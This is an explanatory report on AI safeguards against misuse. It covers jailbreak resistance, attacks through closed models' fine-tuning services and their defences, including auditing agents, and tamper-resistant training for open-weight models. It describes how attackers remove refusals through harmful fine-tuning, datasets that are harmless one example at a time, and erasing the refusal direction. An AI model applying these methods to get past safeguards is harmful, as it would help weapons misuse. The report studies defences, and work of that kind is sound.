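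More capable models don't seem to be much harder to jailbreak. Davies compared models' scores on capability tests with their resistance to jailbreaks and found an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. He attributes the improvement in safeguards to developers' work on them.

Differences within the same systems support this. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Refusals about pathogens shouldn't be inherently harder to get around than refusals about fraud, so the more likely reason is that developers have put far more effort into protecting against biological weapons.

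The leaderboard has similar evidence. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each service blocked a request before the model wrote anything. The table gives the results for the technical requests, which they sent without a jailbreak.

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 80.6% | 97.2% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Chemical | 38.9% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 100% |
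| Radiological and nuclear | 2.8% | 0% | 19.9% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 100% |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, biology is the only domain in which the service blocked most requests and the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreak. This suggests the two companies already have a defence that works against these attacks but use it mainly for biology. They could probably improve quite quickly by extending it to the other domains, though this would also cause more false refusals.

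Blocking requests in advance can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked very few of the requests about chemical weapons and explosives, yet the model resisted all 1,500 jailbreaks. The model's own refusals, or filters on its answers, must have stopped them. The blocking figures also come from plain requests, and a filter that blocks a plain request may miss the same request when a jailbreak disguises it.

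Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards come from more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic put its classifiers around Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers with its ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues also recommend layers that check different things, such as the model's written reasoning and activations as well as the text of prompts and answers, because an attacker who disguises the final answer may leave the reasoning readable.

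OpenAI and Anthropic have also let outsiders examine their safeguards. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported in 2025 that OpenAI had given the AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without those safeguards, and access to its monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its classifiers. Testers with this access can find out which safeguard failed and why, so the company learns more from each attack. But companies that take security seriously are also more likely to invite testers, so it is hard to tell how much the access itself helped.

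Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Since nobody can recall or repair downloaded weights, the public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro will keep working on every existing copy.

### Does one weak system undo the protection of the rest?

FAR.AI argues that everyone's safety largely depends on the weakest advanced model within reach, because an attacker who gets a refusal from one model can try another. FAR.AI's own work is an example. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for the leaderboard, and the lists of harmful details for the graders. They also chose open-weight models to rate how harmful the requests were, because closed ones often refused.

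The help an attacker can get depends on the most capable model they can break, which may not be the one with the weakest safeguards. Suppose the best model could guide someone through nine of the ten steps in a weapons project, and a less capable model with no effective safeguards could guide them through seven. If the best model's safeguards hold, the attacker gets no help with the two extra steps, and in a project where every step has to work, that may decide whether it succeeds.

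This argument applies best to the most capable models. Anthropic's assessments suggest that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities not available elsewhere, and its safeguards restrict access to them. Safeguards are much less useful against requests that DeepSeek-V4-Pro can answer just as well. These probably include requests for the plans GAO obtained, since those plans used information that was already public.

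This protection is also temporary. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the most capable models. The estimate covers overall capability, and the gap may be larger or smaller for weapons-related abilities. If the eight-month gap holds and the leading open-weight models remain as easy to jailbreak, strong safeguards on a new closed model keep its most dangerous abilities out of reach for less than a year.

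Weak closed models are easier to fix than weak open-weight ones. Google and SpaceXAI can add filters to their services at any time, and every jailbreak attempt gives them a chance to notice the attacker. FAR.AI describes the search for a vulnerable model as a race between the attacker's patience and the risk of getting caught. Each company that improves its safeguards makes that search longer, but the attacker can avoid the risk altogether by downloading an open-weight model and running it privately.

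## Can a company sell fine-tuning and keep its safeguards?

A company that sells fine-tuning can only partly keep its safeguards. It still controls the model, so it can screen the customer's examples, shape the training, test the result and filter the model's answers. Each of these safeguards stops some attacks, but researchers have got harmful models through the checks on OpenAI's service. An automated audit designed to find such models caught 56.2% of them at a false alarm rate of 1%. Customers can't fine-tune most of the companies' newest models, which limits the damage, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning.

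### Who sells fine-tuning

The customer uploads example prompts with the answers they want. The company trains a version of its model on them, hosts it and charges for its use. The customer can send requests to this version but never receives its weights. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer must upload at least ten examples and should start with about 50. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes ten as too few to change a model's answers noticeably. That may be true for most business uses, but in 2023 ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

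| Service | Models that customers could fine-tune in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for existing customers only |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini models, four open-weight models, and GPT-5 for selected customers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku and several Llama 3 models |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 2.5 models |

OpenAI has been closing its fine-tuning service in steps, according to its *Deprecations*. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Most models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its notice, so the closure isn't evidence that the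 company found the risk unmanageable.

Anthropic offers even less fine-tuning. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reported that customers could fine-tune only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, and only through Amazon. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed no other Claude model in July 2026, more than two years after Claude 3 Haiku's release. Google also seems to restrict fine-tuning of its newer models. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer asked for permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because only the 2.5 models appeared as options.

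None of these services offers Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so a customer who removes a model's refusals gets a much less capable assistant than the best one on sale. Some services also fine-tune open-weight models. In March 2026, Amazon added fine-tuning for 12 of them, including gpt-oss-120b, to SageMaker AI, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). Checking customers' data adds little safety for open-weight models, because an attacker whose data is rejected can download the same model and train it elsewhere.

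### Screening the examples

Before training, Microsoft scans the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity threshold, the job fails and the customer gets a list of the categories responsible. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* adds that customers can't change the thresholds. None of the four categories is specifically about computer security.

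An attacker has good reason to upload mostly harmless data. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* describes the upload as a mixture:

D = (1 − p) × B + p × H

Here B is ordinary data for some task, H is harmful data and p is the share of the data that is harmful, which the company doesn't know. The finished model still does its stated job well because of the ordinary data, and *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that this hides the loss of safety. If p is small, the company also has to find a few harmful examples among thousands.

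A stricter filter would catch more attacks but also reject more files from honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, customers complain that the company rejected harmless files as unsafe without explaining why. These complaints don't show how common the problem is, but a rejected file can waste weeks of a customer's work.

### Harmless one by one, harmful together

Even a perfect judge of single examples could miss an attack. Suppose a filter gives each training example a harm score and accepts a dataset if every score is below some threshold. If each example in a malicious dataset could equally well have come from an honest customer, any threshold that accepts the honest customers' examples will also accept the malicious dataset. A better scoring method wouldn't help, because the harm comes from what the examples teach in combination.

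In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed that this problem is practical as well as theoretical. They fine-tuned models through OpenAI's service on data in which every example was harmless by itself, and the resulting models answered harmful multiple-choice questions. The attacks also evaded a stronger monitoring system that the researchers had built, although it detected other fine-tuning attacks.

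The answer to a multiple-choice question contains very little information compared with instructions for making a weapon. So the experiment shows that checking examples individually can't be enough, but not that an attacker could get long and accurate technical help this way.

The argument applies to any check on one item at a time, including a filter that checks each of the finished model's answers separately. It doesn't apply to checks on the whole dataset, the model's general behaviour or who the customer is.

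### Safeguards during training

The company runs the training, so it can change what the training aims for. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the customer's examples, which measures how badly the model predicts the answers. The simplest safeguard adds examples of refusals:

L(θ) = L_customer(θ) + λ × L_refusals(θ)

A larger λ gives the refusals more weight. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, as few as ten refusals repaired accidental damage, though the researchers added them after the damage had occurred. Mixing is weak against a deliberate attacker because the model can do well on both parts of the objective by refusing requests that resemble the company's examples and answering those that resemble the customer's.

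A company can also reduce the influence of suspicious examples without removing them. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey, describes a "Bayesian data scheduler" that gives each example a weight according to how likely it is to be safe. The objective is then roughly

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ × ℓᵢ(θ)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and wᵢ is its weight. Imagine 950 harmless examples with a weight of 0.95 and 50 harmful ones with a weight of 0.05. The harmful ones make up 5% of the data but only about 0.3% of the total weight. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) credits the method with effectively suppressing unsafe data. *Antibody* (2026) has a similar aim and tries to weaken the pull of harmful examples without making the model worse at the customer's task. Both approaches depend on telling harmful examples from harmless ones, so data that looks harmless piece by piece may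 well keep nearly all of its influence.

Limiting how far the model can move avoids the need to identify harmful examples. A basic version adds a penalty for distance from the original safe model, θ₀:

L(θ) = L_customer(θ) + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Qi and colleagues made harmful fine-tuning far less successful with a more targeted limit, which restricts changes to the model's predictions for the first few tokens instead of changes to its weights. A company should always use its own original model as θ₀, the point from which it measures distance. Microsoft, for example, lets customers fine-tune an OpenAI model that they have already fine-tuned. If the company measured distance from the customer's latest version, a series of small, permitted changes could add up to a large one.

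The company can instead forbid certain changes. Let g be the change that training would make to some set of numbers in the model, and r a direction of length 1 that matters for refusals. The company can remove the part of the change that lies along r:

g′ = g − (g · r) × r

If g is (3, 4) and r is (0, 1), then g′ is (3, 0), so the model still learns from the customer's data but doesn't move along r. RefusalGuard protects the parts of a model that produce refusals. But in Guo and colleagues' experiments, harmless training left most of those parts intact, so protecting them alone could miss the damage such training does.

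None of these methods is secure against a persistent attacker. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that existing defences collapse when harmful fine-tuning continues for long enough. A company can at least cap the amount of training, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights. It can also harden the model before customers fine-tune it, but *TamperBench* found that such defences largely fail under thorough testing.

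### Testing and repairing the result

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts. It blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. Microsoft runs a simulated conversation with the finished model and blocks the model if it gives harmful answers too often.

When a safety test has a pass mark, the same model can pass one time and fail the next. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of test questions on average, and it passes if no more than five out of 100 answers are harmful. It will pass about 62% of the time. If the customer trains and submits a second, equally unsafe model, the chance that at least one of them passes is about 85%. Results do seem to vary in real tests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150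 versions of two models at different stages of training and with different random settings. A customer reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that a dataset which had once produced a passing model later produced a failing one with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had since released an update to fix the problem.

A bigger difficulty is that a harmful model can look safe in a standard test. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, studied eight attacks whose training examples looked harmless individually. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers only to requests phrased in a particular way, which a fixed list of questions wouldn't include. All eight attacks had got past the existing defences on OpenAI's service.

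The researchers therefore built an auditor, using the language model Claude Sonnet 4, to investigate each fine-tuning job. The auditor can read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It can also adapt that test to what it finds in the data. It then scores the job's risk from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits on each of the eight harmful models and each of five models fine-tuned on harmless data.

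| What the auditor could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms | Detected with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, both models and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, both models and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, both models, adapted test, summary of all the data and ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

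Adapting the test to the data made a large difference. This fits the argument about single examples, since the auditor can form a theory from many examples and check it on the model. The auditor detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time.

The 56.2% figure depends heavily on a single audit. Each set of tools was used in only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. If the company tolerates none, detection with the full set of tools falls to 6.2%. The auditor with fewer tools still detects 45.3%, so a cautious company might prefer it. Some of the false alarms were partly justified, because harmless training had accidentally weakened the model's refusals.

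An audit can still be useful at these rates. Suppose a company receives 10,000 jobs and ten are malicious. The auditor would flag about six of the malicious ones and 100 harmless ones. Only about 6% of its flags would be correct, but staff could review all 106 jobs by hand. They couldn't do that for the flags on billions of chat messages.

When a test finds a problem, the company can try to repair the model instead of rejecting it. Antidote, another method in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, removes the weights that matter most for harmful output. The survey reports that this restores safety with little loss of usefulness. Damage from deliberate attacks may be harder to repair than accidental damage. Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

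### Filters and customer checks

The customer can retrain the model but not the output filter, a separate classifier that checks the model's answers. A good filter can therefore stop a harmful answer after fine-tuning just as it would after a jailbreak, which makes filters one of the more reliable safeguards for a fine-tuning service. An activation probe is less dependable because fine-tuning changes the activations it takes as input.

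However, filters don't fully solve the problem that Davies and colleagues identified, because each of their fine-tuned models' answers also looked harmless on its own. To detect the attack, a filter would have to compare many answers or use what the company knows about the training data.

OpenAI does monitor some customers over time. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system that warns organisations whose requests repeatedly score as high risk, and cuts off their access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. It can also block one end user of a customer's product without blocking the whole company. But OpenAI describes this system for GPT-5 and later models, and the models its customers can still fine-tune are older.

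Vetting customers doesn't depend on recognising harmful data. OpenAI now accepts jobs only from organisations with a record of using the service, and Microsoft limits fine-tuning of GPT-5 to selected customers. Vetting also makes the other checks more effective. If an audit misses 43.8% of malicious jobs and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can open new accounts freely has an 82% chance of getting at least one of three jobs through. If the company verifies identities and bans people after one detected attempt, the attacker may get only one try. But vetting can't stop honest customers from causing damage by accident, and an attacker might steal a trusted customer's account.

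### Between a jailbreak and a download

Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, argued in a policy brief that letting customers fine-tune a closed model brings its risk much closer to that of an open-weight model. This is right about what an attacker gains, since one successful fine-tuning job can remove refusals from every later request.

A company that sells fine-tuning has more control over how its model is changed than one that releases the weights. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), someone who downloads a model chooses the data, the training objective and the number of updates. A fine-tuning service controls most of these choices. It also keeps the weights and training examples, and can link them to the customer's account. If it finds an attack months later, it can retest every model trained on similar data.

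Withdrawing a harmful model is also easy. Microsoft uses LoRA, so it can remove one customer's add-on without affecting anyone else. But the company that trained the original model doesn't always make this decision. Amazon hosts the fine-tuned versions of Claude 3 Haiku, and according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Amazon Bedrock sets its own dates for retiring Claude models. Withdrawal also can't take back answers the attacker has already received, so its value depends on how quickly somebody notices the attack.

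## Can safeguards survive in a model that anyone can download?

So far, determined attackers who have a model's weights have always been able to remove its refusals. Researchers have developed special training to make refusals harder to remove, and in 2024 the developers of the best-known method reported that it withstood thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. In outside tests, however, defences of this kind have lasted several hundred steps at most. In 2026, other researchers attacked 21 open-weight models, including five with special protection, and got every one to answer harmful requests without losing much of its ability. The defences may still be worth having because they do better against weak attacks and accidental damage.

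### What a defence has to withstand

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer no longer controls the training or the filters, so the only safeguards left are those already in the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, therefore treats the remaining risk as depending largely on whether safety training survives further training. It adds that estimates of this risk are less certain than estimates for a model offered only through a company's service.

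Anyone who tests such a safeguard has to decide how strong an attacker to assume. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, each updating the weights once on a small batch of examples. They left out attackers who could spend a large share of what pretraining cost, since those attackers could train their own model.

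If each step uses 64 texts of 2,000 tokens, 5,000 steps of fine-tuning cover 640 million tokens, while developers pretrain on trillions. Removing a defence that lasted exactly 5,000 steps would therefore take less than a thousandth of the compute needed to train a new model.

### How tamper-resistant training works

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), rehearses attacks during training. It has two stages. The first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering. To restrict knowledge about weapons, for example, the researchers trained the model so that dangerous text produced random-looking activations. The second stage repeats these steps, 750 times in the main experiments:

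1. Copy the model and attack the copy by fine-tuning it on harmful data for 64 steps.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
3. Work out which small change to the copy's weights would make it safer.
4. Make that change to the original model, together with a second change that preserves its abilities on harmless text.

The whole procedure looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of L_safe(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_useful(θ)

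The first term is the safety term. It is low if the model stays safe after an attack, averaged over several kinds of attack. The second is the usefulness term, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. The usefulness term is

L_useful(θ) = L_text(θ) + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²

where L_text measures how badly the model predicts harmless text, h gives its activations on that text, and θ₀ is the set of weights at the start of the second stage. The model therefore pays a penalty if it gets worse at ordinary text or starts to process it differently.

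The third and fourth steps treat the attack as adding a fixed amount to the weights. This is an approximation, because a real attack doesn't add the same amount from every starting point. Calculating exactly how each change to the original alters the outcome would mean working backwards through every step of the attack, which may not be feasible. For example, if a model had a single weight and became harmful when it reached 10, an attack might move that weight from 0 to 3. The attacked copy would be safer with a lower weight, so TAR would lower the original, perhaps to −1, and assume that the same attack would then move it only to 2.

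The choice of L_safe turned out to matter a lot. An earlier method simply tried to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then quickly recovered. They got better results by making the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next token in dangerous text. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

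H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the copy assigns to token v. H is zero when the copy assigns one token a probability of 1, and highest when it assigns all tokens the same probability. For refusals, they instead trained the attacked copy to prefer refusals to harmful answers.

The first results were impressive. Tamirisa and colleagues protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then tested it with 28 fine-tuning attacks, most lasting 1,000 steps and some lasting 5,000. The table shows the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons, where guessing would score 25%.

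| Subject | No defence | Best of four other methods, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge without → with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 57.2% | 31.3% | 67.3% → 54.9% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 42.3% | 27.6% | 68.2% → 57.9% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 39.4% | 29.5% | 68.2% → 55.8% |

TAR already had clear weaknesses. It lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10 to 12 percentage points. It also failed against the two attacks, out of 28, that trained only a small number of weights, as LoRA does. This was a serious gap because LoRA is popular and takes little computing power, though Tamirisa and colleagues expected later work to close it easily.

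TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After five kinds of tampering, jailbreaks succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time against the model with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Circuit breakers, which scramble a model's processing of harmful content, held up worse under tampering than ordinary refusal training, with jailbreaks succeeding 84.8% of the time.

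### Weakening harmful updates, or making them backfire

Other defences try to make a model harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes. Representation noising, or RepNoise, pushes the model's activations for harmful text towards random noise. Its developers reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Vaccine trains a model to be less sensitive to disturbances in its internal processing, and Booster aims to reduce the effect of harmful updates.

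Self-destructing models take a different approach and try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain how a method called SEAM does this. Let g be the gradient for harmful text, meaning the direction in which a change to the weights most increases the model's loss on it, and let k be the same for harmless text. One small step of harmful training changes the weights by −ηg, where η is the size of the step. This changes the loss on harmless text by about

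−η × (g · k)

Normally, training a model on harmful text doesn't do much damage to its performance on harmless text. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for the two kinds of text point in opposing directions, and each step of training on harmful text then raises the loss on harmless text. If both gradients have length 2, the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, one step raises that loss by about 0.02. Hundreds of such steps could leave the attacker with a model that complies with harmful requests but is too damaged to give useful answers. SEAM has no effect on attacks that don't involve training the model.

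*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to stop a released model from learning a chosen ability later, even from clean data, while keeping it useful for everything else. Tamirisa and colleagues found that rehearsing longer attacks in TAR gave longer protection, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) extends that approach.

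### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested the protected models that the developers of TAR and RepNoise published. They first used the original attacks and software, but ran each attack five times with some randomness, such as a different order of training examples.

That was enough to break both defences. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks on TAR failed completely and that a third recovered about 45% accuracy on the biology questions. In the re-test, the best of five runs of each attack recovered more than 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. The original figures were within the range of the five runs, so they weren't wrong, but an attacker can keep the best run.

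Averages over many attacks can mislead in the same way. The average of 31.3% for biology, which seems close to guessing, could come from 25 attacks that recovered 27% and three that recovered 67%, and an attacker would use one of the stronger three. The 28 attacks were also less varied than their number suggests, because 20 of those for biology were versions of one method on the same data.

The attack succeeded more consistently after small changes to how it trained the model. Qi and colleagues traced this to the first few steps of fine-tuning, when TAR caused very large updates that seemed to wreck the model before it could relearn anything. When they avoided these updates, the attack recovered most of the knowledge every time. So TAR apparently still relied on disrupting the start of an attack, the weakness its developers had tried to remove by changing L_safe.

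The knowledge was also still in the model. Fine-tuning the TAR model on harmless biology text, which shouldn't have taught it any of the answers, largely restored its accuracy on the weapons-related questions. With RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid much of the model's refusal to answer harmful questions. An early version of the TAR model showed some of the knowledge without any fine-tuning. It scored about 25% on the standard test, but more than 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this, but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

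The claims have since become more modest. The 2024 preprint of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* said that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even after thousands of steps. The abstract of the 2025 conference version says hundreds. Across the field, Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result in tests by others is several hundred steps, and many methods fail within dozens. The defences that last longer usually damage the model's general knowledge and fluency considerably.

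### 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

Studies of tamper resistance are hard to compare if each uses its own attacks and its own measure of harm. *TamperBench* therefore puts all models through the same tests. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. It applies nine attacks to each model. Two use harmless data, as an honest customer would, six use harmful data, and one changes the model's activations while it runs.

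For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 settings, for about 7,500 attacks in all, and kept the setting that produced the most harmful model. The researchers measured harmfulness by the StrongREJECT score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

They also counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the usual test of general knowledge. A model that scored 45% before tampering could fall no lower than 40.5%. Without this limit, the program would sometimes have chosen models that complied with harmful requests but were much less capable. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, for instance, scored only 18%, down from 59%.

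Even with the limit, at least one attack raised each model's harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights all reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The Llama models among them had no clear advantage, despite their substantial safety training. The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of fine-tuning that teaches the model to obey a jailbreak. Its average score was 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, at 0.82 when it could change every weight and 0.81 with LoRA.

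Only two of the five published defences made a noticeable difference. Contrastive representation learning (CRL), an extension of circuit breakers, reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but had almost no effect on deliberate attacks. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, the largest improvement on deliberate attacks. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 of the 27 percentage points lost were due to answers that weren't in the requested form, and the rest to wrong answers. Few people would choose a model this damaged, and an attacker could just download the undefended one.

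The published models might have been unrepresentative, so the researchers also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Booster, CRL and two others left the average harmfulness score after deliberate attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models. Two more reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to less than 0.10 and still left an average harmfulness score of at least 0.70. TAR reduced the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

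The defences did much better against a weaker attack, which allowed at most 64 steps of training on data that was only 2% harmful. The researchers tuned the settings of two defences for this attack. Booster then cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In most cases, tuning also reduced the damage to the model's abilities. But against the full-strength LoRA attack, every harmfulness score was still 0.82 or higher.

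The weaker attack isn't a realistic test for a downloaded model, because nobody can limit how long the attacker trains it or how much of the data is harmful. It is closer to what a fine-tuning service faces. A defence like Booster may therefore be more useful to a company that runs such a service than to the developer of an open-weight model, although the results vary a lot between models.

Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of tests. After harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81. The attack that teaches obedience to a jailbreak gave almost the same score for both Qwen models. These tests covered only two large models, neither with a special defence, so they don't show whether defences work better at that size.

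A second benchmark gives an even worse picture of TAR. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tuned 11 models on harmful data for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each test they calculated

safety × ability

where safety is the share of weapons-related biology questions that the model gets wrong, and ability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The final score is in effect the average over the whole attack. A model that stays safe for 400 steps therefore does better than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally harmful.

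TAR came last with 0.145, while an undefended Llama model of the same size scored 0.316. The TAR model got about 92% of the dangerous questions wrong, but its average accuracy on the general tests was only 14%. Guessing would do better on most multiple-choice questions, so the model seems to have lost much of its ability to answer questions in general. A model protected by latent adversarial training scored 0.321, which is practically the same as the undefended model's score, especially as each test had only 100 questions.

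### Tampering without any training

TAR, SEAM and most similar defences assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues tried two cheaper methods that involve no training, erasing the refusal direction from the weights and supplying the start of the answer. Protected models that had answered fewer than 10% of harmful requests now answered between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the set of requests. (One TAR model had answered 29% even before the attack.)

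The table shows the effect of erasing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three collections of harmful requests.

| Requests | Ordinary refusal training: before → after | SEAM: before → after | TAR: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection, as expected, since only training triggers its trap. TAR did better on BeaverTails, but its other two results are unclear because Kuo and colleagues report 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench in another experiment, for what should be the same attack. Supplying the start of the answer was much less effective on these models, succeeding 6% to 13% of the time except on the one TAR model that was already unsafe.

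These rates favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 versions of each edited model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. But against SEAM, the five versions that did best on a separate set of requests still succeeded on 69% to 95% of the requests in the three collections. A single version succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails and 84% of AdvBench, but only 8% of HarmBench.

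The attack also left the models' general knowledge almost intact. Using a single chosen edit throughout changed their MMLU scores by no more than 1.5 percentage points. The defences had already lowered the score by more than that, from 68% to 63% with SEAM and to 47% with TAR.

According to Kuo and colleagues, the defences fail because they are meant to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour, while an attacker only has to get past the refusals to reach what the model already knows. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports similar weaknesses in a self-destructing Llama model and two others. It recommends that developers test a model against attacks on its prompts, activations and weights before releasing it.

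Kuo and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). "Abliteration" is a common name for erasing the refusal direction. ART works like TAR but trains the model against this attack rather than against fine-tuning. It erases the refusal direction from a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that such a copy would be less harmful. They tested ART on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, alone and combined with other defences.

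| Defence | Success of harmful fine-tuning | Success of erasing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART helped against the attack it was trained to resist, but on its own it did nothing against fine-tuning. TAR and ART together gave the best protection, but both attacks still worked on a large share of the requests. On a small Gemma model, ART reduced the success rate of erasing the refusal direction from 93% to 49% but raised false refusals from 0% to 11%. TAR's 83% in this experiment compares with 26% in the earlier one, although both used the same size of Llama model and the same collection of requests. Results that vary this much between experiments are a weak basis for deciding whether to release a model.

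Each new defence so far has covered one or two kinds of tampering. Casper and colleagues list several others that can weaken safeguards, including removing some of the weights, storing them less precisely and merging two models. They note that researchers haven't yet tested tamper-resistant training against these methods. Some of the methods are ordinary ways to make a model smaller or cheaper to run, so a user might remove a safeguard by accident.

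### Is it worth raising the cost?

Defenders of this research can reply that any lock can be broken. Qi and colleagues mention a rating for safes which certifies that an expert with common tools will need at least 15 minutes to get in. Buyers find this useful because they know what the safe protects against and can have a guard check it often enough. Qi and colleagues accept that tamper-resistant training may likewise make attacks harder in some cases, and ask its developers to state equally clearly which attacks it withstands.

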